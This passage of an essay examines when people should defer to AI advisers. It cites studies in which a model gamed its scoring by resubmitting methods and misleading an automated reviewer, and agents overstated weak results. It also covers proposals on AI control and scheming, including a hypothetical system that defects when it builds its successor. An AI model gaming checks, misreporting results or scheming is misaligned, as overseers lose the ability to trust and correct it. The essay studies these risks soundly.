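- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the four conditions holds, the user should defer, and the user's own reasons make no difference. This view is closer to preemption than its name suggests, since Grundmann's version of preemption already makes exceptions for questions outside the expert's field and for evidence the expert hasn't considered. Lange adds that users can give the system the missing evidence and ask again. But a changed answer may only show that the system tends to agree with its users, a known fault of language models.

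Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Systems that read medical images come close if they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results. A general-purpose chatbot is less likely to qualify, because nobody has validated it on most of the questions it will answer.

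Other philosophers deny that an AI system can be an expert, however accurate it is. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. On this view, a person who has successfully made an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority. So a patient whose doctor uses such a system should ask whether to trust the two together.

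But adding a person doesn't always make a system more reliable. The buyers in the used-car experiment did worse than the AI they could overrule. One could reply that those buyers had not properly made the system their own, but then a patient would need some way to tell whether the doctor had.

A more recent dispute is about whether people should trust AI systems as they trust human experts. According to PhilPeople, Eloïse Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026) rejects the argument that laypeople can trust AI systems as blindly as they trust human experts, since they can't see how either reaches its answers. Majszak and Sartori reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026) that the comparison was never meant to prove that AI is an expert, only that it could be a source of authority and trust. They also think an AI system could be both a scientific instrument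 and an expert.

Boisseau is right that opacity doesn't justify trust, since a quack's reasoning is opaque too. Patients trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow because those experts have track records, training and colleagues who would object to their mistakes. An AI system needs comparable support. But Majszak and Sartori are right that this support could exist without settling whether the system is an expert. Under Dorst and colleagues' definition, deference doesn't require a source that understands anything, since a listener can defer even to the objective chances of a roulette wheel.

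An adviser's understanding matters more in cases that its track record doesn't cover. A doctor who knows why a drug works can judge whether it will work in a patient unlike any earlier one, while a system that has only matched patterns may give an equally confident but wrong answer.

### Work with a measure of success and work without one

Two 2026 studies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on AI research show how much an AI system's performance can depend on the kind of question. In one, the model received a score for each attempt, and in the other it had to judge its own progress.

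In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had the model try to reduce ten known faults in smaller AI models, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of the model worked on each fault. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

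A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The copies tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which penalises a method for doing poorly on any one test. Scores of 50%, 50% and 2% have an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%.

The methods reduced all ten faults but didn't eliminate them. For every fault, the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a further test hidden from the copies. Methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the researchers targeted only one test, the improvement did not carry over, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

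The AI's best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. But the researchers could submit an idea only once, without testing it, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

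The other study used questions with no numerical score for the model to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the model the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The model had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the model's papers as they would any conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

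The AI agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the researchers' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers criticised their drafts over dozens of rounds, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing course.

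Those AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems the human graders later found. This suggests that AI systems may recognise bad research before they can produce good research. The evidence is weak, because there were only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failings. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

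The studies cover only twelve projects in total. If the kind of work made no difference and two of the twelve were going to fail, the chance that both failures would be the two open-ended projects is 1 in 66. But two rejections out of two are compatible with a success rate of up to 78% on open-ended questions. The standards also differed, since improving on an untrained model is easier than writing a publishable paper.

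Even so, the contrast supports trusting a system only on stated questions. It is also awkward for anyone deciding whether to defer, because the best evidence of the model's ability comes from work where people least needed to trust it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a separate program measured the result, so nobody had to take the model's word that a method worked.

Some caution was necessary even there. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the model resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The count includes only the cases that the monitoring caught, and Opus 4.8 itself confirmed each one.

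### The case for deferring on work that nobody can check

If people trusted AI systems only where they could measure the results, they would have to do all other work themselves. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) that this may become impractical. As AI systems become faster and more capable, a developer that insists on human judgement will fall behind its rivals, some of which may be more reckless. He considers a developer that has only months to act and hands over almost everything, including research on making later systems safe, protection against outside threats, and strategic decisions.

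Greenblatt's argument compares deferring with the alternatives. He thinks that deferring in a rush would be very dangerous, and that gaining more time would be much better. But if a developer faces a 40% chance of disaster if it refuses to defer and 30% if it defers, it should defer, even though nobody would call an adviser with a 30% chance of causing disaster trustworthy. A patient might similarly follow a surgeon they doubt in an emergency. The argument depends heavily on there being no better option, and the developer may be a poor judge of that because it profits from carrying on.

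Greenblatt wants the systems to meet several conditions:

- They must not be scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own while appearing to cooperate.
- They must accept correction and shutdown by the people officially in charge of them.
- They must make a real effort on vague, conceptual work, even if nobody could tell that they hadn't.
- They must have good judgement on questions where the world provides little or no feedback.

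He suggests aiming for systems that match the best human safety researchers in ability and judgement. The systems would also have to stay reliable while thousands of copies at once did the equivalent of decades of human work. He would choose systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

A developer could defer to AI systems on some tasks while people handled the rest, and Greenblatt expects this partial deference to matter well before anyone defers completely. If the systems were good at everything except strategy, people could keep deciding strategy until a later system was ready.

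He also hopes that the first systems won't need to be perfect. If they are good enough, they will work on making their successors more trustworthy, and those successors will do the same, which he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose, for illustration, that the first handover has a 1% chance of going disastrously wrong. If each generation halves the risk for the next, the chance of getting through ten handovers safely is 98%. If the risk stays at 1%, the chance is 90%, and if each generation raises the risk by half, it is 27%.

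Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but he says it is unclear how it works and how hard it is to reach. He guesses that, after a good start and with perhaps a month's lead over rivals, the systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks.

Chen and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence that one model can improve a slightly stronger one. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But Sonnet 5 could aim at the audit's score, and a model that has to improve its successor's judgement on unanswerable questions has no comparable score to aim at.

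### How to test such a system

Greenblatt would rely mainly on tests of behaviour, and suggests several ways to learn about work that people can't check directly. One is to train a model without the later results of a field that people understand better, such as string theory, and see whether it makes sensible progress from the beginning. Researchers could also see whether a model can reproduce or improve on unpublished research. That resembles what Kirgis and colleagues did, and their two rejections show that such a test can expose a weakness that engineering tasks miss.

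Researchers can also study how behaviour changes as supervision gets weaker. Suppose they train three models, using checks that take a minute, ten minutes and an hour per answer, and then examine all three with day-long checks. If the models do about equally well, good behaviour may not depend much on how closely people supervised the training. If quality falls sharply as the training checks get shorter, the researchers should expect trouble on work that would take years to check. Greenblatt doubts that the results would be this clear.

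He also notes that a test can be nearly as large as the real task. If the systems will have months to work at 50 times human speed, a trial lasting a fifth as long could cover several years of human-equivalent work. But people might then need years to judge the result.

*Training AI to do alignment research* proposes that developers put their questions to a "parliament" of AI advisers and defer to it if it reaches better conclusions than people otherwise would. To check this, developers could withhold all training data from after 2020, then test whether the advisers can forecast later events or make discoveries that people have since made. The standard is suitably modest, since the advisers need not be perfect. But the test can use only questions whose answers are now known, and the answers to the developers' hardest questions may never be known.

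In his tests, Greenblatt mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming, tampering by outsiders, and systems behaving differently because they recognise a test. He acknowledges this, and says that for a careful developer with months to spare, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming. His proposal therefore leaves out what may be the largest danger for the developers most likely to follow it.

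### Objections and replies

Deferring to an AI system can be dangerous even if the system is honest. Bowkis (2026) argues in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems with no wish to sabotage safety research could still produce convincing but badly mistaken assessments of whether a new system is safe. Much of this research has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. Training a system to satisfy human reviewers would then leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

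Suppose a system's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They find 74 of the 100. Suppose training then removes exactly the kinds of errors they caught, leaving 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones in the next batch, and a second round does the same. The batch after that will contain about 17 errors, of which the reviewers will find only two. Training was worthwhile, since it cut errors from 100 to about 17, but someone who sees only the reviewers' count fall from 74 to 2 could think the work has improved much more than it has.

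Bowkis adds that AI mistakes may not look like human ones, and that people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. Greenblatt's experiments with weaker supervision partly address this, because a stronger check can reveal how much a weaker one missed. The experiments work only if some check is strong enough to find the subtle errors. Greenblatt concedes that in philosophy and other conceptual work, extra effort may not produce a highly accurate answer to compare with.

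*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a more hopeful reply. It suggests first automating research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Chen and colleagues' success makes the first stage look realistic. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at engineering and poor at deciding what it should show, so success at the first stage doesn't guarantee success at the second.

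Human experts disagree so much about AI risk that it may also seem hopeless to look for an AI system with good judgement about it. Greenblatt replies that experts who disagree could each still have good enough judgement, and that more evidence would settle many of their disputes. People would face the same disagreements if they did the work themselves. This is a fair reply to anyone who would prefer human researchers, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

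The hope for steady improvement between generations also faces an objection. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers a system that does every six-month task honestly but plans to defect once it has the job of creating its successor. Its record would be perfect until then, so the decision to give it that job would have to rest on more than the record. The paper suggests that people or other AI systems might detect such a plan in the system's thinking.

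Developers may not want an honest adviser either. Greenblatt points out that a system that understood the situation well might conclude that its developer was being reckless, and say so. The developer would then have a reason to train that honesty out of it, or to ignore advice to slow down. The developer would be like a surgeon who earns a fee for operating and also chooses and trains the person who gives the patient a second opinion.

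### One adviser on many linked questions

Trusting an AI system on each of several questions doesn't justify trusting its overall plan. Suppose a system correctly tells a patient that an operation has a 10% chance of causing one complication and a 10% chance of causing another. The operation is worth 6.25 to the patient, minus a loss of 100 if both complications occur. If the system treats the complications as independent, it will calculate a 1% chance of both, an expected loss of 1, and recommend the operation. But if one hidden weakness causes both complications, they always occur together. The expected loss is then 10, and the patient should decline.

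The patient may have excellent grounds for trusting the system on each complication separately but none for trusting it when the complications occur together. Local trust has this limit because no record could cover every combination of answers to even a few dozen questions.

Linked answers from one system may share the same faults. Bowkis lists this as a further reason for concern, since AI systems often have training data and methods in common, and copies of one model have the same internal settings. The effect depends on how people use the answers. Suppose each of four answers has a 5% chance of being wrong. All four will be right 81% of the time if the errors are independent and 95% of the time if they always occur together, so shared errors are better for a plan that needs every answer to be right.

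Shared errors are dangerous, though, when one answer is supposed to catch a mistake in another. Like the guru's followers, four copies of an AI system that all miss the same kind of mistake are no better at catching it than one copy.

When questions depend on each other, people can still trust an AI system only in particular domains if they combine the answers themselves. A doctor can use one system to read a scan and another to check for drug interactions, then work out what the two results mean for the patient. This narrow trust can also work if enough past cases show how complete plans turned out.

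Deferring to an AI system only in some domains stops working when the system also divides up the task, chooses which questions to ask and combines the answers. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering, but the projects still failed because of how the agents chose and connected the steps. Greenblatt expects a developer would probably give an AI system a broad mandate and let it instruct other copies of itself. He says people could divide the work into parts instead, but thinks the parts would still have to be very large.

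### What people must keep deciding

Greenblatt would leave people in charge of long-term questions that depend on values, such as how the world should be governed. The AI systems would deal with urgent dangers and preserve people's options. A 2026 Forethought essay argues instead that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. It says such systems are likely to be more virtuous than people, as well as smarter and better at making decisions.

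People could test part of that claim by comparing the systems' forecasts and plans with their own. The claim about virtue is much harder to test, because a system that wanted power would have a strong reason to appear virtuous. If people handed over the decisions and were wrong about the systems' virtue, they might be unable to take them back. So even someone who finds Forethought's argument plausible has a reason to keep the power to reverse the handover until there is better evidence.

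Another, simpler reason for people to keep decisions about values is that they usually know their own values best. An AI system might help Bennett's breast-cancer patient think about what her job meant to her, but its record in reading scans wouldn't show that it had weighed the job correctly.

Letting people make the final decision isn't much protection if all their information comes from the AI system. A minister who picks from three options, for example, depends largely on whoever wrote them. Greenblatt doubts that having AI systems advise while people keep the highest strategic choices would noticeably lower the standard the systems have to meet.

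People therefore also have to decide which questions a system may settle and what evidence would make them withdraw their trust. Greenblatt proposes that the systems keep assessing how well deference is going and bring people back in if that seems better. That could be useful, but the systems would be relying on the same judgement they are assessing, so if that judgement is poor, the assessment will be too.

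To overrule a system, people must also be able to do some of the work themselves. Lange warns that specialists who always defer may lose the skill to notice when a system has failed. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors read a random sample of scans before they see the system's results. The doctors would stay in practice, and the hospital could look for errors in the cases where their readings differed from the system's.
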